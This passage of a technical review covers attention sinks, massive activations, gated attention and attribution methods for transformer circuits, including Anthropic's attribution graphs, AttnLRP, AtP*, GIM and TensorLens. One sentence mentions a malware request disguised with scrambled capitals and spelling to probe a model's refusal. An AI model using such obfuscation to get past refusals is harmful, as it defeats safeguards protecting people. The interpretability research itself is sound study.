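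GPT-2's attention sink forms differently. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, attribute it to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these components still develop sinks, so the circuit that produces the sink in one model may differ from the circuit in another.

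### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

Sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens, but neither requires the other. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30% of its attention to one position in the first half of the text.

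| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

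The second and third rows have far smaller activations than the unchanged model but about as many sinks or more. The fourth row has activations ten times as large but far fewer sinks, probably because the small heads had too little room to keep the sink's key separate from the other keys. When the MLPs were replaced with plain linear layers, 59% of heads still had sinks and the largest activation was 688, so the quadratic amplifier produces massive activations efficiently but isn't required for them.

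Extra output normalization does not reliably prevent massive activations in practice, since Gemma-3-12b has both.

If normalization discards a vector's length, it is puzzling that models learn such long vectors at all. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that the reason lies in training. Let $v_1$ be the first token's value in some head, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's mixed values at position $t$. Then

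$$\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal L = \sum_{t} A_{t1}\, g_t$$

Every later position that attends to the sink sends part of its gradient back to it. In the models examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions. The Jacobian of normalization contains a factor of $1/\sigma$, so a longer vector passes less of this gradient back to earlier layers.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model, weakening the gradients through short value vectors without changing the forward computation. The massive activations shrank considerably, while the sinks largely remained. This is good evidence that gradient pressure helps cause massive activations, though only in dense Llama-like models of modest size. It also suggests that the extreme length mainly helps training, while the forward pass uses the direction.

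### Whether transformers need sinks

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention can't solve one kind of task without a sink. Each input starts with BOS and contains one trigger token among tokens with random content. The model has to output the average of the non-BOS tokens so far at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. This task resembles the behavior of the apostrophe head, which acts only when a condition is met.

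For a model with a single attention layer, the theorem says that for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero there is an error threshold with the following property. If the model's worst-case error is below the threshold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its attention satisfies

$$A_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i \text{ after BOS}$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives substantial weight to ordinary tokens at a position where it must output zero. Then its output-value matrix must map those tokens to nearly zero. But the model uses the same matrix at the trigger, where it must output the tokens' average. Two inputs that differ only in one of those tokens would then get almost the same output at the trigger, although the correct averages differ.

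For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a strong sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In an experiment on a model with four layers of four heads, one head gave BOS almost no attention, while others had clear sinks. Ran-Milo also constructed a solution without a sink, using attention that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1.

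Gated attention, another way around the constraint, keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's result by a gate computed from the stream at the current position:

$$h_i = W_O\Big(g(x_i)\odot\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_V\,x_j\Big)$$

Each entry of $g(x_i)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the gate can shrink what the head writes to almost nothing, wherever the head attends. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens.

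| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Head output, separate for each coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Head output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Head output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Values, before the head mixes them | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Head output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

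The best gate nearly eliminated the sink and improved the model's predictions. It also helped with long texts. After the team extended the context windows of two smaller models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on the RULER benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ungated one.

These results don't contradict Ran-Milo's proof, which explicitly exempts gated attention. With a gate, a head can output zero without an output-value matrix that erases the tokens, so the first step of the proof doesn't hold. The last row of the table fits this explanation. The gate there couldn't close, so it gave the head no way to switch off, and the sink stayed almost as strong as without a gate. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models, where a gate for each head that depended on the stream cut the share of heads with sinks to 6.4%, but a gate that ignored the input left it at 41.3%.

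The theorem also doesn't establish how many sinks a language model needs. The model that Sun and colleagues trained only on later positions used ordinary softmax attention. It had sinks in 13% of its heads, but its perplexity matched the unchanged model's. This result is compatible with the theorem, which requires one sink somewhere, and suggests that many sinks in standard models are avoidable.

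Models also don't always use the alternatives they are given. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned sink in each head, an extra term in the softmax denominator that absorbs attention without adding a value. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when a learned sink was added, it took over in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design omits the learned sink. Rizwan and colleagues found that gating didn't reproduce the published effect in models with about a million parameters, though models that small are weak evidence about large ones. Gating is nonetheless used in large models such as Kimi K3, which has it in all 24 of its full-attention layers and uses a form of linear attention in the other 69.

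For circuit analysis, gating replaces one problem with another. A separate gate for each coordinate changes the head's effective output-value matrix to $W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(g(x_i))\,W_V$, which differs from token to token. A single scalar gate per head only rescales the matrix and leaves its directions fixed. It did almost as well in Qiu and colleagues' experiments and would be much easier to analyze.

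### Over-mixing and training dynamics

Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that sinks prevent it by keeping many heads inactive. If they are right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should need more sinks.

The Llama 3.1 figures fit the prediction about size. To test the prediction about length, the team trained 120-million-parameter models on texts of different lengths, using 5 billion tokens for each model. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts, although the models' losses were similar. In Gemma 7B, the team also changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other positions. It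 spread much more when they removed BOS from the prompt.

The Gemma experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing BOS can badly damage a model that has always seen it, and the extra spread may partly reflect that damage. The results on length are also hard to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues. In their models, the share of heads with sinks barely changed when the maximum length rose from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and it collapsed when they excluded early positions from the training loss. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text when distant text is not useful. In both accounts, a sink lets a head ignore most of its context, but the accounts differ on which training conditions make this useful.

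A third explanation is that training favors concentrated attention even when the task doesn't require it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a minimal model that multiplies a trainable value matrix by a softmax over trainable scores. Many settings solve its classification task equally well, including some that spread the weight evenly. But gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, drives the weight onto a single entry. An entry with a slightly better value gets more weight, which makes its value improve faster and increases its weight further.

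This is compatible with the necessity proof, which concerns what any accurate solution must look like, regardless of how training finds it. The proof could explain some sinks, and training dynamics could explain the rest. Shi and colleagues report that partly weakening the first token's constant direction improved Qwen3-4B, for example raising its score on the knowledge test MMLU from 53.8% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but it also suggests that standard training produces stronger sinks than models need.

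### Reading attention patterns

A large attention weight on the first token is poor evidence that information flows from it. A head moves the weight times the value, $A_{ij}W_{OV}x_j$, from position $j$. If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.05, its contribution has length 0.045. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.2, more than four times as long. An attention map would suggest the opposite because it shows only the weights. Chen and colleagues also observed unusually short values at sink tokens in the models they trained, so the pattern is not unique to the Gemma head. Researchers can avoid this mistake by ranking positions by the length of their contribution or, better, by its effect on a later component.

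Some methods, such as the first version of Franco and Crovella's tracing, leave sinks out. Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that in the original GPT-2, attention to BOS stays high through the later layers. After GPT-2 is trained further to use few attention connections, attention to BOS occurs mostly in the first three layers, with almost none from layer 5 onward.

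Ignoring the sink altogether would hide part of the explanation, because it is often the main competitor for attention. Whether a head attends to token $j$ or stays inactive depends on the difference between that token's score and the first token's, $s_{ij} - s_{i1}$. The first token's score is easier to explain than most. If the first token's key is nearly a constant $k^*$, then

$$s_{i1} \approx (W_Q x_i)\cdot k^* = x_i\cdot (W_Q^{\top}k^*)$$

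If the normalization scale at the query position is frozen, this score is a linear function of the residual stream at that position, so it splits into one term per earlier component. Components that write along $W_Q^{\top}k^*$ increase the head's attention to the sink, and those that write in the opposite direction help activate the head. With rotary position encoding, the direction also depends on the query's distance from the first token.

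The weight on the sink can carry information too. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes an induction head built by hand in which BOS acts as a pseudo-count, an imaginary observation that keeps the model from being too sure after seeing little evidence. Suppose the head finds $m$ matching positions with equal scores and ignores everything else except BOS. If $\alpha$ is the weight of BOS relative to one match, the output is

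$$h_i = \frac{\sum_{\text{matches}} W_{OV}x_j + \alpha\, W_{OV}x_1}{m+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a single match gets half the attention and nine matches together get 90%, so the weight on BOS falls as evidence accumulates. An analyst who dismissed that weight as idle attention would miss its role in setting the head's confidence. The example proves only that a transformer could work this way, but it is a good reason to check what a sink's value vector contains before discarding the sink.

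### The sink's output as a bias

If the normalized first-token vector is nearly the same in every prompt, so is its value. Writing $b_h$ for this value in head $h$, the head's output splits into

$$h_i \approx A_{i1}\,b_h + \sum_{j\ge 2} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

For a head that always gives the sink about the same weight, the first term is a constant vector, like a learned bias. Even a short vector can matter when hundreds of heads each add one. Attribution by source token would credit this term to the first word of the prompt, although replacing that word would barely change it. It makes more sense to measure $b_h$ on a few unrelated prompts and report it as a property of the head.

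The bias also affects the choice of ablation. Zeroing a head's output removes the bias along with the prompt-specific information, and later components may rely on the bias. Replacing the output with its average keeps most of the bias. Forcing the head to attend only to the first token, as Stolfo and colleagues did with induction heads, puts the head in a state it often enters on its own.

### Ablating the first token

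Ablating the first token itself is much more disruptive, because many heads use it as an attention sink. The remaining weights in each head grow so that they again sum to 1. If a head gave the first token 95% of its attention, every other weight becomes 20 times as large, and a head that was writing almost nothing now writes a full-sized average of ordinary tokens' values. The resulting change in the output is therefore weak evidence about whether the first token carried information relevant to the task.

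Barbero and colleagues measured the damage in models with 120 million parameters. They trained one model with BOS always in first position and tested it with and without BOS. They trained another without a fixed BOS.

| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink at the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS always first | BOS and text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
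| No fixed BOS | Text only | 65.2% | 2.70 |

The first model needs one particular token to form its sinks, and its predictions collapse without it. The second turns whatever token comes first into a sink, so it doesn't need BOS. Circuit researchers should therefore follow the BOS convention used in the model's training. Accidentally leaving out BOS can amount to a large ablation of every head that relies on it.

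Activation patching is safer than deletion at the first token. Once the massive activations have formed, that token's vector hardly differs between prompts, so copying it from another prompt should leave the attention sinks intact. But a small patching effect there doesn't mean that the position is unimportant, because the patch barely changes the vector and so can't show whether the model depends on it.

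### Training feature dictionaries

Vectors with massive activations have large norms, so they can dominate the training of sparse autoencoders and the reported average reconstruction error.

One solution is to exclude the tokens most likely to cause problems. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, collected no activations from BOS, end-of-text or padding tokens. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes the same exclusions for dictionaries trained on attention outputs. But a filter based on special tokens can miss some massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, they appear on whatever ordinary word comes first, and in other models they also appear on some periods and newlines. Filtering by the norm of the activation vector would catch these cases.

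The alternative is to rescale every vector to the same length. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) does this for GPT-2 Small, setting each input to length $\sqrt{768}$. The first token then counts no more than any other, and the dictionary still learns to represent it.

Even so, a low reconstruction error at the first position can be misleading. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that vectors there are generally more than ten times as long as elsewhere, except in the early layers and the final layer of GPT-2 Small. The autoencoders reconstructed these vectors unusually well relative to their length. Yet in the layers with these long vectors, replacing the originals with their reconstructions hurt the model's predictions more at the first position than at others. The paper suggests that the large directions matter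 mainly for predicting other tokens. If so, the damage at the first position may understate the total damage, because every later head that uses the sink receives the same slightly wrong key and value.

A dictionary trained without sink tokens is not trained to reconstruct them accurately. When researchers test a circuit by replacing a model's residual stream with such a dictionary's output, they should keep the original vectors at the sink positions. Otherwise, the test mixes errors in the circuit with the effects of inaccurate sink vectors.

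## Freezing and linearizing the obstructing parts during analysis

Most circuit analysts deal with these obstacles by freezing them. They run the unchanged model on one prompt, record its normalization scales and attention weights, and treat those values as constants. Everything between one component's output and a later component's input is then linear, but only for that prompt.

### Anthropic's local replacement model

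Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, apply this approach to a whole model. Freezing attention and normalization still leaves the MLPs, which Ameisen and colleagues replace with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce their outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and becomes active if the reading exceeds a threshold. It then writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

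$$\hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The team trained transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for an 18-layer research model. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on a typical token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the research model, with attention and normalization running as usual, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the team kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

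To match the original model more closely, the team builds a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. This model reuses the attention patterns and normalization scales from the original model's run on that prompt. It also adds an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. As a result, all its activations and logits match the original model's.

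### Why a feature's input is an exact sum

An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to the input of every later one. Take a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ with activation $a_s$, and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$. Let $d_s^{\ell}$ be the vector that $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the vector with which $t$ reads the stream. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

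$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

$J_\ell$ is a Jacobian that carries the reading vector back from the target's layer and position to layer $\ell$ at the source's position. The team computes it with stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalization scales and the MLP outputs, so the software treats these quantities as constants when it takes derivatives. The resulting Jacobian is a sum over paths through the model. At each step, a path either stays in the residual stream or passes through one attention head, which multiplies the vector by a fixed attention weight and the head's output-value matrix.

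The edges into a feature add up exactly because every term in the stream it reads can itself be split. Each MLP output is a sum of feature writes and an error term. Each head output, once the attention weights are fixed, is a linear function of earlier streams, which split in the same way. Dividing by a fixed scale preserves the sum. Leaving out constant biases, the input to feature $t$ before its threshold is therefore

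$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where $s$ runs over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Only the feature's own threshold is still nonlinear. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The team prunes it to the nodes that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behavior explained by about 20%.

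Cross-layer features also simplify the graph where the residual stream grows with depth. A model has to keep amplifying information it still needs, or later writes will outweigh it. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a prompt about Copenhagen gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1. This graph is easier to read, but its causal structure differs from the model's. Some Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

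Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,800 hours for the 9B model with 5 million features.

### Matching the output and matching the response

The error terms guarantee an exact match on the original prompt, so the match is little evidence that the explanation is good. An untrained transcoder would match just as well, but its graph would consist mostly of errors. A more informative measure is how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. In one example from the research model, the tokens' share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with per-layer ones. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the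 team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

A local replacement model can also match the original on a prompt but respond differently to an intervention. In the first worked example on normalization, the writes $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ give a stream of length 5 and an output of 0.6. A model with the length frozen at 5 gives the same output. If the first write doubles, the frozen model predicts 1.2, but the real output is $6/\sqrt{52} = 0.83$. If the second write doubles instead, the frozen model predicts no change, but the real output falls to 0.35.

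Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond. In one test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. Influence along all paths also predicted an ablation's effect on the model's output better than direct edges or the feature's activation did.

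The researchers held the original model's attention patterns fixed during these interventions, so the tests could not reveal errors caused by freezing attention. They also point out that with fixed attention, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to agree with the graph. The experiments therefore mainly test whether the later effects in a chain follow as predicted.

A stricter test applied the same small change to both models and compared how their internal states shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 alone implies an error of at least $1-0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the error one layer out comes from the direction of the shift, and the frozen model gets the size roughly right.

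Further downstream, the errors compound. The predicted direction gradually gets worse, and the predicted size can become completely wrong. The size errors are especially bad with larger transcoders, even though these reconstruct the MLPs more accurately, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well a replacement model will predict interventions. The team suspects that the missing normalization causes the size errors. That would fit the worked example, where the real model rescales the stream after a change but the frozen model does not.

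The graphs did much better in the team's case studies. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place but kept the correct tens digit. When they did the same for the final 9 in 59, the model answered 91, which does not fit this pattern.

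Such experiments support the broad outline of a mechanism but not the strength of individual edges. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often by more than was needed to switch them off, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The graphs' much finer predictions remain mostly untested.

### When attention determines the answer

Freezing attention patterns leaves more unexplained than freezing normalization scales. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases the missing explanation of attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". They chose case studies in which attention was not central, so their success on those cases is not representative of prompts in general.

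The omission can also affect a graph that otherwise makes sense. The research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters, but "National" has almost no influence on the output. The team hypothesizes that "National" matters mainly by steering attention.

QK attribution later filled part of this gap. These graphs have no equivalent for frozen normalization, so confidence neurons still appear to do almost nothing.

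### Freezing only the backward pass

Researchers can also freeze the nonlinear parts without building a replacement model. They run the original model as usual and change only the rules for passing importance back from the output to the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of such methods, starts with an output score and divides it at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same.

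TransformerLRP, the method from *XAI for Transformers*, treats attention weights as constants, as it does the normalization scale. All the relevance of a head's output therefore goes to the values that the head moved, and none goes to the queries and keys. Anthropic's graphs also omit the contribution of queries and keys.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an attempt to include them. Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. For a head's output $O_p = \sum_k A_k V_{kp}$, where $p$ is a coordinate of the output, the weight on position $j$ receives

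$$R_{A_j} = \sum_p \frac{A_j V_{jp}}{2\,O_p}\,R_{O_p}$$

The values receive the other half. The method then passes the weights' share through the softmax to the scores,

$$R_{s_j} = s_j\Big(R_{A_j} - A_j\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

and divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

AttnLRP's softmax rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input. Substituting $R_{A_k} = g_k A_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient with respect to the weight, gives $s_j A_j (g_j - \sum_k A_k g_k)$, which is the score multiplied by its own gradient. AttnLRP therefore has the same problem of vanishing gradients under attention self-repair. Adding the same constant to every score also changes the relevance, even though the attention weights stay the same. With scores of (2, 0, 0), the second position always gets zero relevance, whereas with (3, 1, 1) it usually does not.

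### The proof against equal splitting

Equal splitting, AttnLRP's rule for products, also violates implementation invariance, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proved. This axiom requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same explanation.

Their counterexample multiplies three numbers, $y = x_1x_2x_3$, with $x_1=2$, $x_2=3$ and $x_3=4$, so that $y=24$. A network can multiply $x_1$ by $x_2$ first or $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, and halving the relevance at each multiplication gives different relevance scores for the two orders.

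| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Change in output if the input is set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The team then trained small attention models without a softmax on images of handwritten digits. Such a model can multiply queries, keys and values in either order and get the same output. AttnLRP's attributions for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. For both orders, the attributions had a correlation close to zero with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one input is removed.

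A method can satisfy the axiom and still be inaccurate. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, gave identical results for both orders, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so we can't reorder them. The proof therefore gives reason to suspect that the numbers partly reflect how the network groups its operations, but it doesn't estimate the resulting error in a language model.

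You et al. also compared AttnLRP with the simpler frozen rule, which they call CP-LRP, in BERT. On SST, a set of short movie-review sentences, the frozen rule's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer reviews in IMDB, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the improvement came from freezing attention in the middle and later layers.

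Ignoring queries and keys gives better results, possibly because AttnLRP uses the slope of the softmax at a single point, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a token. Including a noisy estimate of the attention pathway may then be worse than leaving the pathway out. But the evidence comes from one older text-encoding model, and the ranking depends on the test. In a test that removed many tokens in order of importance, AttnLRP did slightly better than the frozen rule on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and slightly worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75).

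### The softmax correction in AtP*

AtP*, a refinement of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the slope of the softmax altogether. For a patch to a query or key, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses a gradient only for the steps after them. With $A'_k$ for the weights after the patch, the estimated effect is

$$\sum_k g_k\,(A'_k - A_k)$$

The AtP* formula corrects for softmax saturation. Suppose a head gives 99% of its attention to a token with value 1 and the rest to a token with value 0. Their attention scores before the softmax differ by 4.6. If a patch makes the scores equal, the head's output falls by 0.49. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of only 0.05 for this fall, while the AtP* formula gives 0.49.

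It does not correct for self-repair between two tokens with the same value. The formula correctly gives zero for a patch that removes only one of them, but this does not measure their combined effect.

### GIM and the effect of joint changes

Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to address the joint effect. It leaves the forward pass as it is and modifies the backward pass in three ways.

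- It freezes the normalization scale.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, much as AttnLRP does. This applies to queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two readings in a gated MLP.
- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature before taking its derivative, which means dividing the scores by a number above 1 (they chose 2) so that the weights become more even.

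A numerical example from the paper explains the halving. Suppose the input is 3 and the query and key weights are 4 and 5. The query is then 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but multiplying the input by its gradient gives 360, because the gradient adds the input's effect through the query to its effect through the key. Halving corrects this only if a change affects both the query and the key. In an induction circuit, the earlier head acts through the keys, so halving would underestimate its effect on the score. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for single components.

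GIM's temperature change keeps the gradient from vanishing. Suppose three positions have scores (5, 5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0). Lowering both high scores to zero reduces the head's output by 0.33, but the ordinary gradient predicts a reduction of only 0.02. Using the weights at temperature 2 in the same derivative formula raises the prediction to 0.19. However, the modified gradient overestimates the effect of lowering only one of the two scores, predicting a reduction of 0.09 when the actual reduction is 0.003. GIM is therefore unsuitable for predicting the effect of a single patch at one key position.

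### How well GIM performs

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the connections between components. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share $k$, replaces the rest with activations from another prompt, and measures how much of the full model's logit difference the circuit recovers. A recovery $f$ of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than replacing everything. Two scores summarize the results over circuits of all sizes:

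$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM leads clearly on CPR but only ties with integrated gradients on CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model's behavior. Its CPR of 2.13 means that, averaged over sizes, its circuits favor the right answer about twice as strongly as the model does, because they leave out connections that work against that answer. The rankings used for CMD don't distinguish connections that help from those that hurt, so GIM's advantage probably lies in making that distinction. Edin and colleagues offer the same explanation, and they object to CMD because it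 penalizes methods for finding connections with negative effects.

On a few tasks, the benchmark also includes real patching of one connection at a time. On the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, this scored slightly higher than GIM, with a CPR of 2.30 against 2.24. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it scored much lower, at 1.21 against 2.02. A gradient method can outperform real patching because the benchmark removes many connections together, and patching them one at a time doesn't measure how they interact.

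The team also used GIM to find the most important input tokens for seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on six datasets covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They scored each method on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output as tokens are removed, starting with the most important, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same measure with the least important tokens removed first, so lower is better.

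GIM had the best scores for most combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over AttnLRP was small. Across the five models with results for both methods, average comprehensiveness was 0.69 for each, and average sufficiency was 0.36 for GIM and 0.39 for AttnLRP. The paper lists TransformerLRP among the methods compared, but the results table has no scores for that method, so it is unclear how much GIM improves on simply freezing attention.

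Edin and colleagues tested each modification on five models and all six datasets, and the results show more about what matters in the backward pass. Averaging their published scores over the 30 combinations gives the following averages.

| Backward pass | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No modification | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Only frozen normalization | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Only halved products | 0.49 | 0.56 |
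| Only softmax temperature | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| All three (GIM) | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| GIM without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GIM without halved products | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| GIM without softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Freezing normalization hardly helps on its own, but together with halving the products, it accounts for nearly all of GIM's improvement. This also explains why AttnLRP, which uses both changes, performs nearly as well as GIM. The softmax correction, the part of GIM designed for attention self-repair, adds little on average. In Qwen-2.5 3B, however, leaving normalization unfrozen improved comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets, though it usually made sufficiency worse.

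These tests concern input tokens, because the equivalent tests on circuits would have taken much more computation. The softmax correction could matter more for circuits, where researchers rank the connections that feed queries and keys. Edin and colleagues expect the improvements to carry over to circuits but did not test each change there.

### TensorLens and the limits of exactness

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, take freezing as far as it can go. They write the whole transformer as a single linear operator whose entries depend on the input. Attention weights and normalization scales become constants, as in the other methods. For the MLP's curved function $\phi$, they replace $\phi(z)$ with $z$ multiplied by the fixed ratio $\phi(z)/z$. Each layer is then a linear map, and multiplying the maps together gives an operator $\mathcal T_X$ for the input $X$. Leaving out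 biases, it reproduces the model's output exactly:

$$F(X) = \mathcal T_X(X)$$

The operator has an entry for every pairing of an input coordinate at any position with an output coordinate at any position, or $L^2D^2$ entries for $L$ tokens and $D$ coordinates. For 128 tokens in a model with 2,048 coordinates, that is about 69 billion numbers. Atad and colleagues limited their experiments to models of up to about a billion parameters and moderately long inputs. To make the operator readable, they reduced it to one number for each pair of tokens. One version splits a chosen logit into contributions from the input tokens that sum to the logit.

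Contributions that add up exactly to the output are not unique. Take $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(3,4)$, where the output is 12. The linear functions $4x_1$, $3x_2$ and $2x_1 + 1.5x_2$ all give 12 there. The first assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the second assigns it to $x_2$, and the third splits it equally. Attention weights multiply values in the same way. TransformerLRP and TensorLens credit only the values, while AttnLRP gives half the credit to the weights and half to the values. All these choices preserve the total, so a correct total does not show which one is right. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of their linearizations, including the one for $\phi$, for simplicity.

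A linear operator that matches a function exactly at one input does not necessarily predict the effect of small changes to that input. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the frozen linear function is $3x$. At $x = 4$ it gives 12, while the tangent line gives 15 and the true value is 16. The frozen function has half the slope of $f$ at $x = 3$ because it treats one of the two factors as a constant.

The paper does prove a bound on the error when the input changes by $\epsilon$:

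$$\lVert \mathcal T_X(X+\epsilon) - F(X+\epsilon)\rVert \le \lVert \mathcal T_X\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert + \lVert F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\rVert$$

The bound is a weak guarantee. It follows from the match at $X$ and the triangle inequality, so any linear operator with the same output at $X$ satisfies it. The right-hand side also includes the model's entire real change, so the operator could miss that change completely without violating the bound.

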